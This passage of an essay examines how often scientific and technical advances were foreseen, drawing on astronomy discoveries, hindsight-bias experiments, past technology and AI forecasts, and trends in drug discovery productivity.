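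In the 1990s two teams observed distant exploding stars to measure how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. In 1998 they reported that the expansion was speeding up, and physicists call the unknown cause dark energy. *SNAD* (2026) describes this as an unexpected result "in some sense", which is fair because the teams expected the opposite, but the idea was not new. Einstein had put a term that could speed up the expansion into his equations in 1917, and in 1995 Lawrence Krauss and Michael Turner argued that the evidence favoured bringing it back.

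### Predictions that the finders did not know about

Penzias and Wilson found the microwave background in 1965 while trying to explain excess noise in a sensitive antenna at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Robert Dicke's group at nearby Princeton was building a receiver to look for radiation left over from the Big Bang. Penzias and Wilson understood what they had found only after Penzias learned of that project by chance.

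Kellermann, Cordes and colleagues (2009), in *The exploration of the unknown*, report that Dicke did not know of the earlier prediction either. They credit it to a 1946 paper by Gamow, although the figure of about 5 degrees dates from 1948. Several people had also come close to the discovery:

- In 1941 Andrew McKellar found that molecules between the stars behaved as if something were keeping them at 2.3 degrees above absolute zero. Nobody connected this with the prediction until after 1965.
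- In 1961 E. A. Ohm of Bell Laboratories reported excess noise in an antenna.
- Two Soviet scientists who did know of the prediction read Ohm's paper, mistranslated it, and concluded that the noise came from the atmosphere.

If Dicke's group had finished its receiver a little sooner, the microwave background would be a standard example of a successful prediction, though the theory and the physics would have been the same. As with PCR, much of the delay occurred because researchers had not connected facts already published.

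Pulsars are also a mixed case. In 1934 Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky proposed that some exploding stars leave behind neutron stars, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball some 20 to 30 km across. Most astronomers assumed they would be too small to see. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell, a graduate student at Cambridge, was studying how the solar wind makes distant radio sources twinkle. Her charts grew by 100 feet of paper a day, and in them she noticed a signal that pulsed about every 1.3 seconds.

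Bell's supervisor, Antony Hewish, told her the signal was man-made interference. But it came back every 23 hours and 56 minutes, the time the Earth takes to turn once relative to the stars, so Bell knew it came from a fixed point in the sky. Other scientists soon explained pulsars as spinning neutron stars that sweep a beam of radio waves past the Earth. Bell and Hewish had not known of Baade and Zwicky's paper, which did not mention radio pulses anyway.

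### How many astronomical discoveries were planned?

*Discovering the Unexpected in Astronomical Survey Data* (Norris, 2016) reports that only seven of 17 major astronomical discoveries in the previous 60 years were planned, and credits the count to the radio astronomer Ron Ekers. *The SKA Mid-frequency All-sky Continuum Survey* (Norris, Basu and colleagues, 2014) gives the total as 18. Both papers cite a 2009 talk by Ekers, but the published version, *Big and Small* (Ekers, 2010), contains a graph and neither total.

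The graph uses a list from a 2004 paper that Ekers helped to write, Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues, in *The Exploration of the Unknown*. It has 17 entries, all from radio astronomy, and the first is from 1933. The paper also marks where theory played a part:

| Role of theory | Discoveries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Helped to motivate or guide the search | 6 | The radio signal of hydrogen gas, molecules between the stars |
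| Predicted the result, but the finders did not use the prediction | 2 | The microwave background, apparent faster-than-light motion in distant galaxies |
| None marked | 9 | Quasars, pulsars |

Theory guided six of the 17 discoveries (35%) by this classification, one fewer than in Norris's count. Even six may be too many. One is the first gravitational lens, a galaxy whose gravity bends the light of an object behind it and produces a double image. Fabian (2009), in *Serendipity in Astronomy*, says its discoverers were making routine measurements of quasars when they noticed two with identical spectra. Moving it out of the theory-guided group leaves five, or 29%.

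The share of discoveries that count as foreseen is much higher if a prediction only has to have existed, rather than to have influenced the finders. Theorists had predicted eight of the 17 discoveries in some form, or nine (53%) if the work on neutron stars counts as a prediction of pulsars.

The list is also a poor sample of astronomy. Wilkinson and colleagues chose discoveries that illustrate the value of exploring. Their paper argued that the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope then being planned, should be flexible enough to find the unexpected. Radio astronomy was also new for much of the period, and Ekers notes that serendipitous discoveries are more common when a field is new.

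Wilkinson (2015), in *The SKA and the Unknown Unknowns*, lists ten more radio discoveries and judges that the telescopes' designers partly foresaw one and did not foresee the other nine. This is a weaker test of surprise, because the designers of a general-purpose telescope may not have in mind a discovery that theorists could have told them to expect. For example, one of the nine is a slow wobble in a pulsar's spin that follows from Einstein's theory of gravity.

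### The Hubble telescope's ten greatest discoveries

Norris also compares the plans for the Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990, with its ten greatest discoveries:

| Status | Discoveries |
|---|---|
| Key project | A better measurement of how fast the universe is expanding |
| Planned by individual scientists | The galaxies around quasars, the masses of giant black holes, the atmospheres of planets around other stars, the shapes of planetary nebulae (gas shed by dying stars) |
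| Unplanned | Dark energy, a comet's collision with Jupiter, very deep images of distant galaxies, disks of dust around young stars, the galaxies that produce gamma-ray bursts |

The claim that only one in ten discoveries was planned is based on the first row alone, which contains the single key project. Adding the four planned discoveries in the second row raises the share to half. Norris writes in one place that at least half of major discoveries in astronomy are unexpected, and in another that 90% are. The 90% figure probably comes from counting only the key project as planned, but that classes four planned discoveries as surprises.

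One in ten is also less striking than it seems. Lallo (2012), in *Experience with the Hubble Space Telescope*, explains that Hubble had only three key projects, so they could hardly have accounted for most of a top ten. The third project surveyed ordinary patches of sky, and its planners expected many of the interesting findings to be unplanned. The deep images that Norris counts as unplanned were a more ambitious version of this survey.

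The meaning of "planned" in the second row is also unclear. Astronomers did not find a planet around an ordinary star until 1995, so nobody could have had detailed plans to study such a planet's atmosphere when Hubble was launched. If later plans count, the comet should count too, because astronomers knew about the collision a year ahead and arranged to observe it with Hubble. But a planned observation can still have a surprising result. For example, Hubble's measurements of black holes revealed that their masses are closely related to the masses of their galaxies' central bulges.

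Norris took the list from *National Geographic* and admits that it is subjective. The same ten items appear in a 2005 NASA press release, *Hubble Celebrates 15th Anniversary with Spectacular New Images*, so the magazine may have used NASA's selection. Publicity lists favour attractive pictures, which may be why this one includes planetary nebulae. In *Hubble's Top Scientific Discoveries*, Livio ranks dark energy, a surprise, first and the expansion rate, a key goal, second.

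### New instruments and the space of possible observations

The astronomer Martin Harwit argued in his 1981 book *Cosmic Discovery* that the most important discoveries in astronomy follow new technology, usually within about five years. He also found that the discoverers had often built their own instruments and had often trained outside astronomy.

Harwit's idea can be pictured as a space of all possible observations. Its dimensions include the wavelength of the light or radio waves, how faint a source the instrument can detect, how fine a detail it can separate, and how quickly it can record a change. Each telescope covers only part of this space. When a new instrument covers a previously unobserved part, astronomers may see things that were already there.

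Some pulsars are strong radio sources, but earlier radio telescopes were not designed to detect rapid pulses. A receiver that averages the signal over ten seconds, for example, blurs seven or eight of the pulses Bell saw into a steady signal. Military radar, however, is designed for pulses. Kellermann recounts that in 1967 Charles Schisler, operating a warning radar in Alaska, independently found several pulsars. He traced one to the Crab Nebula, but his work remained secret for about 40 years.

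Gamma-ray bursts, brief and extremely powerful explosions in distant galaxies, were also discovered with military equipment. The United States had launched the Vela satellites to watch for secret nuclear tests, and they picked up gamma rays from space. *The Dawes Review 13* (2025) calls this one of the best-known cases of serendipity in the study of changing objects in the sky.

An instrument can be productive even if the original argument for it was wrong. The Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico was 1,000 feet wide because its designer overestimated how large a dish he needed to study the upper atmosphere. Kellermann and colleagues point out that a much smaller and cheaper one would have been enough. Astronomers used the larger dish to find Hulse and Taylor's pair of neutron stars and, in 1991, the first planets outside the solar system.

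Harwit's thesis does not show that theory is useless. LIGO was a new instrument too, and its builders knew what they were looking for.

### When experts expected the wrong thing

Theory has sometimes delayed discoveries. In the early 1960s astronomers could not explain the spectrum of 3C 48, a radio source that looked like a nearby star. John Bolton, a radio astronomer, suggested that the spectrum was shifted by 37%, which would make the object extremely distant. Jesse Greenstein, an expert on spectra, rejected the idea and wrote a long paper attributing the spectrum to rare elements in a star. About two years later Maarten Schmidt found a similar shift in another source, and astronomers realised that both were quasars, the very bright centres of distant galaxies. Greenstein withdrew his paper and later told the astronomer Kellermann that he had been "afraid to go out on a limb".

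In 1968 the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory rejected a proposal to look for water molecules in space because theorists expected the signal to be too weak. Another group then detected a remarkably strong signal with a much smaller telescope. Natural processes were amplifying the signal, as a laser amplifies light.

Astronomers had spent years searching for planets around ordinary stars. They expected other systems to resemble ours, with giant planets on slow, wide orbits that would be hard to detect. The planet that Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found in 1995 was about as massive as Jupiter but circled its star every four days. According to Fabian, this made the star move at about 60 metres per second, compared with the 12.5 that Jupiter causes in the Sun. The planet was therefore easier to detect than astronomers had expected.

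### The James Webb telescope

The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, was designed mainly to find the first galaxies, trace how galaxies grew, study the birth of stars and planets, and examine planets for conditions suitable for life. It detects infrared light because the expansion of the universe stretches light from the earliest galaxies to infrared wavelengths.

One of the biggest surprises has been the small, bright objects called little red dots. *Spectroscopy-informed Deep Learning Searches for Photometric Little Red Dots in JWST Surveys* (2026) says astronomers have reported hundreds of them, mostly from about 500 million to 2 billion years after the Big Bang. That is more than current models of early galaxies and black holes can easily explain. One interpretation, from a 2026 *Nature* paper cited by *Spatial decomposition of Little Red Dots with JWST/NIRSpec IFU*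 (2026), is that they are young giant black holes wrapped in dense gas.

Astronomers expected early galaxies to be mostly irregular because they had little time to settle. Roth (2025), in *Mega-MUSE Nearby Galaxy Serendipity Survey*, cites the Webb telescope's discovery of disk-shaped galaxies from the first 2 billion years as a recent example of an unexpected result. These galaxies include Alaknanda, a large, well-formed spiral from about 1.5 billion years after the Big Bang.

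Webb's planners intended the telescope to study early galaxies, but they did not predict the little red dots that astronomers found in the same observations. Those observations could therefore count as planned or as a surprise, depending on whether one starts from the telescope's goals or from its discoveries.

### Why particle physicists predict more

Ekers has a good explanation for why some fields have more successful predictions than others. A theory with few adjustable parts allows only a few outcomes, so researchers can use it to predict what an experiment should find. A complex object such as a galaxy allows so many outcomes that any one prediction is less useful, and astronomers usually have to observe first and explain later.

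The search for the Higgs boson shows how much a precise theory can help. By the 1980s experiments had confirmed much of the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and the forces between them other than gravity. The model predicted how a Higgs of any given mass would behave and decay, but not what its mass was. Theorists also knew that without the Higgs or something to replace it, their equations would give probabilities above 100% for some collisions at very high energies. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva could reach the energies needed to settle the question, so its builders could be fairly confident of finding either the Higgs or something new. Experiments there found the Higgs in 2012.

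No astronomer had a theory of this kind for the sky in 1960. Wilkinson quotes Shrinivas Kulkarni as saying that discovery matters in astronomy because "we are not sufficiently imaginative to construct the Universe" from basic principles.

Whether discoveries are predicted depends more on the state of a field's theories than on whether the field is physics or astronomy. Before the Standard Model, particle physicists had plenty of surprises, including the muon, a heavy relative of the electron found in cosmic rays in the 1930s. Astronomers make precise predictions where they have a simple theory, as they now do for the patterns in the cosmic microwave background.

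A tested theory can also fail to predict what happens outside the range in which people have tested it. Many physicists expected the collider to produce the extra particles of supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model, but the searches that followed the Higgs discovery did not find them. The collider's design may also favour predicted results. As Fabian notes, it produces so much data that most has to be thrown away immediately, and unexpected events can go unnoticed if nobody thought to keep them.

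### Scoring physics and astronomy

For these discoveries, "route" means how and where to look. Many have little practical use, so the last column also covers their main importance in science. The scores apply to the years just before each discovery.

| Discovery | Foreseen goal | Foreseen route | Recognisable in advance | Foreseen use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Positron | No | Yes | Partly | No |
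| Neutrino | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Higgs boson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gravitational waves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microwave background | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Dark energy | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| High-temperature superconductivity | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pulsars | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Radioactivity | No | No | No | No |
| Nuclear fission | No | No | No | No |

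The cosmic microwave background gets a "partly" for its goal because Dicke's group was looking for it, but Penzias and Wilson, who found it, were not. It also gets a "partly" on the third question because some leading astronomers still rejected the Big Bang in 1964. The positron's route counts as foreseen because any physicist who took Dirac's theory seriously could have looked for a track that curved the opposite way from an electron's in a magnetic field.

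## Hindsight, legend and the test of written forecasts

Most judgements about whether experts could have foreseen an advance are made by people who already know it happened, which can make it look more predictable than it was. For example, anyone judging today how plausible the Big Bang's leftover radiation seemed to experts in 1964 knows that the radiation exists. Popular stories have the opposite problem, because they often make planned work look like luck. Forecasts written beforehand avoid both problems, but they have gaps.

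### Hindsight bias

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003) measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of how likely it was. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them read a false ending.

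In one version of the experiment, the average estimates for the war were:

| Outcome | Group with no ending | Group that read this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurka victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, which gave 24 such comparisons. The estimate rose in all 24, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

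The endings also changed which facts the students thought important. Those who read of a British victory gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. Similarly, a historian who knows that penicillin works will notice the reports from the 1870s that moulds held back bacteria, though few doctors at the time had reason to pick out those reports.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as if they had not known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who did not know the ending, and those who knew it guessed 8.7 points too high. A historian judging whether experts would have recognised a solution in advance has a very similar task.

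People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Weeks or months later, the same people remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The scientists in the Japanese and American survey may have made the same mistake.

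FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one successful replication and two failed ones. Chen and colleagues replicated the second experiment with 890 people in 2021, but Seda and colleagues failed to find the effect in 2025. The figure of about 10 points is therefore only a rough guide.

Hindsight bias makes a count of surprises too low. An error of 10 points could easily turn a "no" into a "partly" in a doubtful case, though it would not make cisplatin look predictable. Fischhoff also found that hindsight raised the estimates for unlikely outcomes the most in relative terms. In the table, the estimate for the least likely outcome more than doubled but remained well below 50%.

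### Legends and tidy papers

Legends tend to inflate the count of accidental discoveries. The stories of Pasteur's forgotten cultures, the open window that let in Fleming's mould and the Bari disaster as the origin of chemotherapy are all false or doubtful. A lucky moment is easier to remember than months of injecting hens with cultures of different ages, because it has a date, a place and a hero and requires no knowledge of bacteriology. Stories of accidents are also useful to people who want to argue against planning research.

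But correcting a legend does not always change whether a discovery counts as an accident. Fleming's mould was an accident wherever it came from, and nitrogen mustard was partly one even without the Bari story. Of these three legends, only Pasteur's makes a mainly deliberate search look like an accident.

Scientists also hide accidents that happened, as Robert Merton and Elinor Barber pointed out in their history of the word "serendipity". A scientific paper normally presents a question, a method and a result in logical order, and leaves out the false starts and lucky breaks. Someone who relies on papers will therefore undercount surprises. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues gave much the same reason for thinking they had undercounted drugs discovered by accident.

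These errors are unlikely to cancel out. Legends form around famous discoveries, while papers that make research look more orderly than it was affect ordinary work too. Legends mostly change beliefs about the discoverer's aims, rather than about what experts would have expected, which is where hindsight bias has most of its effect. Laboratory notebooks can correct a legend, as Pasteur's did, but their readers still know how the work ended and so can still be biased by hindsight.

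### Clarke's expected and unexpected inventions

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke included a table of expected and unexpected inventions in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*. *Welcome to the Future*, an essay that grades old predictions, lists the 18 items in the expected column. They include cars, submarines, spaceships, telephones and robots, but also immortality, telepathy and communication with the dead. The unexpected column includes X-rays, electronics and carbon dating.

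Clarke's table is not a record of forecasts. Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, knows of no data behind it and thinks Clarke asked whether each invention would have baffled a brilliant inventor of the past. In the original chapter, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), Clarke says that Archimedes, Leonardo, Galileo and Franklin would understand a helicopter or a diesel engine, but not a television or a nuclear reactor.

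This resembles asking whether experts would have recognised a solution in advance, except that Clarke's experts lived centuries too early and he supplied their answers himself. The test is very strict because nearly all modern electronics would fail it, including improvements that every engineer expected.

Clarke's distinction between two kinds of failed forecast is more useful. In a "failure of nerve", experts have the necessary facts but refuse to believe what follows from them, as when the astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that human flight was impossible. In a "failure of imagination", the vital facts are still undiscovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never know the chemical composition of the stars. Within a few decades, scientists were studying it with the spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light. The doubts about Lauterbur's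 MRI method were mostly failures of nerve, but nobody could have foreseen X-ray pictures in 1894 because X-rays had not yet been discovered.

Clarke went too far in claiming that no scientist could have predicted the atomic bomb or the nuclear reactor. In 1934 Ida Noddack suggested that a nucleus might split, and the physicist Leo Szilard applied for a patent on a nuclear chain reaction, although he did not know which element would sustain one.

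However, a single early prediction proves little about what informed experts expected. Roger Bacon wrote about flying machines in the thirteenth century, but with enough people speculating, somebody will have imagined almost anything. Asking a group of experts is a better way to find out what they expected.

### Two forecasts from the 1960s

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) gave forecasts in six areas, looking up to fifty years ahead. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. According to *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), published by RAND, which also conducted the study, 82 experts considered subjects such as medicine, space outposts, artificial intelligence and weather control.

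RAND's article says many of the predictions came true, and mentions artificial organs and oral contraceptives. Predicting oral contraceptives was not bold, because US regulators had already approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. The experts could only have been predicting better pills or wider use.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade each forecast. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, gives the scale:

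1. "Bingo": a remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay": a good prediction that came true
3. "Not Yet": it might still happen
4. "Oops": just wrong
5. "What?": as in "What were they thinking?"

About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the list and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close.

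The results varied by field. Albright divided the forecasts into nine groups:

| Field | Judged correct |
|---|---|
| Computers and communication | About 80% |
| Health; biotechnology and agriculture; materials; aerospace; defence; environment; infrastructure and transport; lifestyle | 50% or less in each |

Albright's explanation is that computing was already following steady trends in 1967. Machines were becoming cheaper and more capable, so forecasters could work out what people would be able to afford to do with them, even without knowing how engineers would keep the trends going. Medicine had no comparable trend from which to predict, for example, when the next antidepressant would arrive.

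It is hard to say whether 45% is a good result because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same 100 ideas as a baseline. *Welcome to the Future* offers a crude baseline, a 1981 chronology of miscellaneous predictions, 19% of which came true. But these predictions covered politics and social life as well as technology, and one writer graded them. Kahn and Wiener were probably overconfident in any case. They wrote that they would agree with about 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. If they meant that this share would come true by 2000, they were right about half as often as they expected.

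The hit rate also does not measure how many innovations surprised people. Suppose 45 of the 100 forecasts came true. If there were 90 major innovations by 2000, Kahn and Wiener had listed half of them, but if there were 300, they had listed only 15%. The 55 failed forecasts do not count as surprises here either, because the innovations they predicted did not happen. To measure surprise, a researcher would have to start with the innovations that happened and check which ones anyone had listed.

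A forecast's omissions can matter more than its mistakes. The four experts on sex who contributed to the 1981 book correctly expected more people to use condoms to prevent disease, but did not foresee the AIDS epidemic.

### The right milestone at the wrong time

A forecast can be wrong about what will happen, how it will happen or when. Jules Verne was right that people would travel towards the Moon from Florida, but he had them fired from a cannon. Kahn and Wiener's forecast of mining with nuclear explosives was mostly wrong about what would happen. Before an advance arrives, it can be impossible to tell whether a forecast is wrong about what will happen or only about when. In 1984 Margaret Heckler hoped that an AIDS vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. She was too optimistic about the date, but nobody yet knows whether such a vaccine is possible.

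Albright's scale separates "Not Yet" from "Oops", but averaging the judges' grades can blur that distinction. If four judges give a forecast 1 and the other four give it 5, the average is 3, or "Not Yet", although no judge chose that grade.

Recent forecasts about AI have mostly named dates that were too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions, including his own, with the results:

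| Milestone | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
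| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers' median date for the mathematical milestone was about 28 years too late. The milestone itself was no surprise, since it was listed in the survey, but the researchers might not have thought of it themselves.

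Some forecasters made the opposite error. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario of very rapid AI progress. They found most of the qualitative predictions on schedule, but measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later revised to 75%.

These forecasts include little about how progress would happen. Todd did make one prediction about this in March 2025, when he expected four sources of progress to keep working through 2028: training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. All four were still working in October 2026. Predicting the sources of progress is a better test of foresight than predicting a date, but this prediction was fairly easy because developers were already using all four.

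### What a fair test would need

A forecaster in 1964 could get credit for predicting artificial organs without saying how anyone would make them. A fair test would require forecasts to describe the method as well as the result.

The organisers would choose the goals and decide how specific an answer had to be. Ehrlich, for example, foresaw that a synthetic chemical might cure syphilis, but not which one, so whether he passed would depend on the level of detail required. Experts would then name the kinds of solution they expected and give each a probability, leaving some for "none of these". For HIV, they might estimate the chance that the first effective vaccine will work by inducing broadly neutralising antibodies. The organisers would keep the forecasts sealed so that the forecasts did not influence the research.

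To test whether experts can recognise solutions in advance, the organisers would also show them untested proposals and ask which would work. The proposals would have to include some that later failed, because otherwise an expert who said yes to everything would get a perfect score. At the end of the period, a separate panel would list the field's most important advances, including any that met none of the original goals.

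Parts of such a test already exist. In autumn 2023 the Federation of American Scientists (2024) and the forecasting platform Metaculus recruited a small group of specialists to review five life-science proposals. The organisersworked with each project's leaders to define two milestones, and reviewers made three forecasts per milestone. The method came from a paper by Chiara Franzoni and Paula Stephan. Because each proposal already contained a route to its goal, the pilot could test only whether experts recognise a promising idea, not whether they could have thought of it.

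Franzoni and Stanaj (2026), in *Causal impact of content expertise on predictions of biomedical research outcomes*, set out to study how specialist knowledge of a topic affects predictions of research results. The answer would help decide who should count as an informed expert, since the specialists who know a field best may also be the most attached to its usual methods.

The main obstacle is time. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that a proper experiment on long-range forecasting would take at least ten years to produce results. Even ten years might be too short, because the goals reached first would probably be those researchers already knew how to approach. Stopping then would leave out many of the problems most likely to need an unexpected discovery.

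## Whether more experiments bring more surprises

Even if nobody can forecast a surprise, a field might get more of them by running more experiments. Drug research is a good test case because companies became much faster at making and testing chemicals between 1950 and 2010. Over the same period, they produced fewer and fewer new drugs per dollar spent.

### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell and three colleagues calculated how many new drugs US regulators had approved for every billion dollars the industry spent on research, after adjusting for inflation. The number had halved about every nine years since 1950, which is about a hundredfold fall over sixty years. They called the trend Eroom's law. The name is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement in computer chips.

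Laboratory methods have become much faster and cheaper. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. Testing a library of chemicals against a protein became ten times cheaper from the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing is over a billion times faster than in the 1970s.

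The 2012 paper proposed four main causes of the decline:

- New drugs have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap old ones.
- Regulators have become more cautious, which makes trials larger and more expensive.
- Companies tend to add people and money to research without much regard for the return.
- Companies have overestimated how well molecular biology and mass screening can pick out drugs that work in patients.

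Only the complaint about mass screening concerns whether experiments lead to discoveries. Stricter regulators would reduce the number of drugs per dollar even if laboratories were discovering as much as before. Approvals include both drugs found by plan and drugs found by accident, so Eroom's law doesn't measure how many discoveries were surprises. It does show that a huge increase in testing doesn't by itself produce a similar increase in drugs.

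The decline stopped around 2010. Scannell writes in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that US regulators had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and that the number then roughly doubled. He cites a 2020 analysis by Ringel and colleagues, who found that fewer patients were eligible for each of the newer drugs, partly because companies were concentrating on rare diseases. Many rare diseases have a simple genetic cause, which makes it easier to build a good laboratory test for a treatment.

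*The endless frontier*, a study of more than 50,000 drug projects between 1990 and 2017, also found a recovery. Failure rates had fallen at every stage of human testing, and companies were abandoning weak projects sooner. But the recovery is small compared with the earlier fall, and approvals vary from year to year, with only 37 in 2022, the fewest since 2016. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* estimates that only about 10% of drugs entering human trials gain approval.

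### Screening with and without a target

If mass screening against chosen proteins was partly to blame, older methods might have done better. Between 1999 and 2008, US regulators approved 50 small-molecule drugs that were first in their class, meaning they worked in a new way. By one count, 28 of them came from phenotypic screening, which looks for a useful effect without choosing a target, and 17 came from target-based discovery, although it had received most of the industry's attention.

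The difference was greatest for drugs that act on the brain and nervous system, where phenotypic screening led by seven to one. Target-based discovery led by five to three among cancer drugs, and by 83 to 30 among "follower" drugs, which work in the same way as an earlier drug. This fits the idea that targets are most useful once someone has shown that acting on them helps patients.

A later count, covering 1999 to 2013, seems to show the opposite. It attributes 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based discovery and only eight to phenotypic screening. The two counts sort the drugs differently:

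| | 1999–2008 | 1999–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Small molecules found through a target | 17 | 45 |
| Biologics, such as antibodies | 25, in a separate group | 33, counted as target-based |
| Drugs found without a target | 28, all called phenotypic | 33, of which 8 called phenotypic |
| Other | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 75 | 113 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how drugs are classified. Researchers usually design an antibody to act on a known protein, so it is reasonable to call antibodies target-based. Counting them that way in the earlier period gives 42 target-based drugs against 28, which reverses the result.

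The later count also defines phenotypic screening more narrowly, as the testing of large and mostly random collections of chemicals. It puts 25 other drugs in a separate group because their developers started from a compound with a known effect. One of these, nitisinone, treats a rare inherited disease and comes from a family of weedkillers.

The extra five years also matter because the median time from the first published idea to approval was 22 years. All but four of the 33 drugs found without a target originated before 1985. Drugs approved around 2000 were therefore a poor test of methods that companies had adopted only in the late 1980s and 1990s. Over the longer period, target-based discovery leads even among small molecules, by 45 to 32.

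Neither count includes failed projects, so the counts can't show which method succeeds more often per attempt. But many drugs in the group of 25 go back to lucky findings made decades earlier, so a surprise can remain useful for a long time. Screens can produce surprises too. Researchers first valued sirolimus because it killed fungi, and it became a transplant drug after they later found that it could suppress the immune system.

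### Trials, value and noticing

A simple model helps to explain why more experiments may not bring more surprises:

surprises found = *N* × *v* × *n*

Here *N* is the number of trials, *v* is the chance that a trial contains something valuable and unexpected, and *n* is the chance that someone notices it. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 trials by hand and then buys robots that can run 10,000:

| | *N* | *v* | *n* | Surprises found |
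|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
| Robots, with equal attention to each trial | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| Robots, with a tenth of the attention | 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| The same, but with less varied trials | 10,000 | 0.5% | 5% | 2.5 |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *v* or *n* for a real laboratory. But *n* probably falls when trials become automatic, because a robot usually records one planned measurement, such as whether a chemical blocks a purified protein. A machine that measured only how well a chemical protected penicillin would have missed the calming effect that led Frank Berger to meprobamate, because the test would not have involved animals.

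*v* can also fall because the easiest trials to add are those that resemble earlier ones. Companies searching for antibiotics, for example, screened soil until they found mostly known drugs. A laboratory that makes 10,000 variants of one molecule has run far fewer than 10,000 independent trials.

In this model, automation could help if software can examine every result for anything odd, because *n* may then stay the same or even rise while *N* grows. However, the software needs data in which the oddity is visible, and someone still has to decide which oddities to follow up.

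### A better test or a bigger library

Scannell and Bosley studied a related problem, the search for the few drug candidates that will work in patients. They focused on predictive validity, or how closely a laboratory test's ranking of candidates matches the ranking they would have in patients. They measured it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it is perfect. They found that when good candidates are rare, raising this correlation by 0.1 can outweigh testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

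A simplified calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose that test scores and true benefits both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a company picks the candidate with the highest score. The expected benefit of that candidate is the correlation multiplied by the expected top score:

| Candidates tested | Correlation | Expected top score | Expected benefit |
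|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.24 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 3.85 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

Testing ten times as many candidates raises the top score only from 3.24 to 3.85, because extreme scores are rare. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 has slightly more effect and requires no extra candidates.

Drug development tests candidates in several stages, so the errors multiply. Scannell and Bosley start with the ratio of good candidates to bad ones. At each stage, they multiply this ratio by the share of good candidates that pass and divide it by the share of bad ones that pass. Suppose there is one good candidate for every 10,000 bad ones, and each of three stages passes 50% of the good and 5% of the bad. Each stage improves the ratio tenfold, so the final ratio is 1 to 10. If the first stage instead passes 25% of the bad candidates, the final ratio is 1 to 50.

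A library ten times as large, with the same mix of candidates, would not change either ratio. It would contain more good drugs, but also ten times as many bad ones to eliminate in animal and human trials, where each test costs much more.

The dye Prontosil shows the value of a good test. It worked in infected mice but not in test tubes, so researchers would have missed it even if they had tested a thousand times as many dyes in test tubes.

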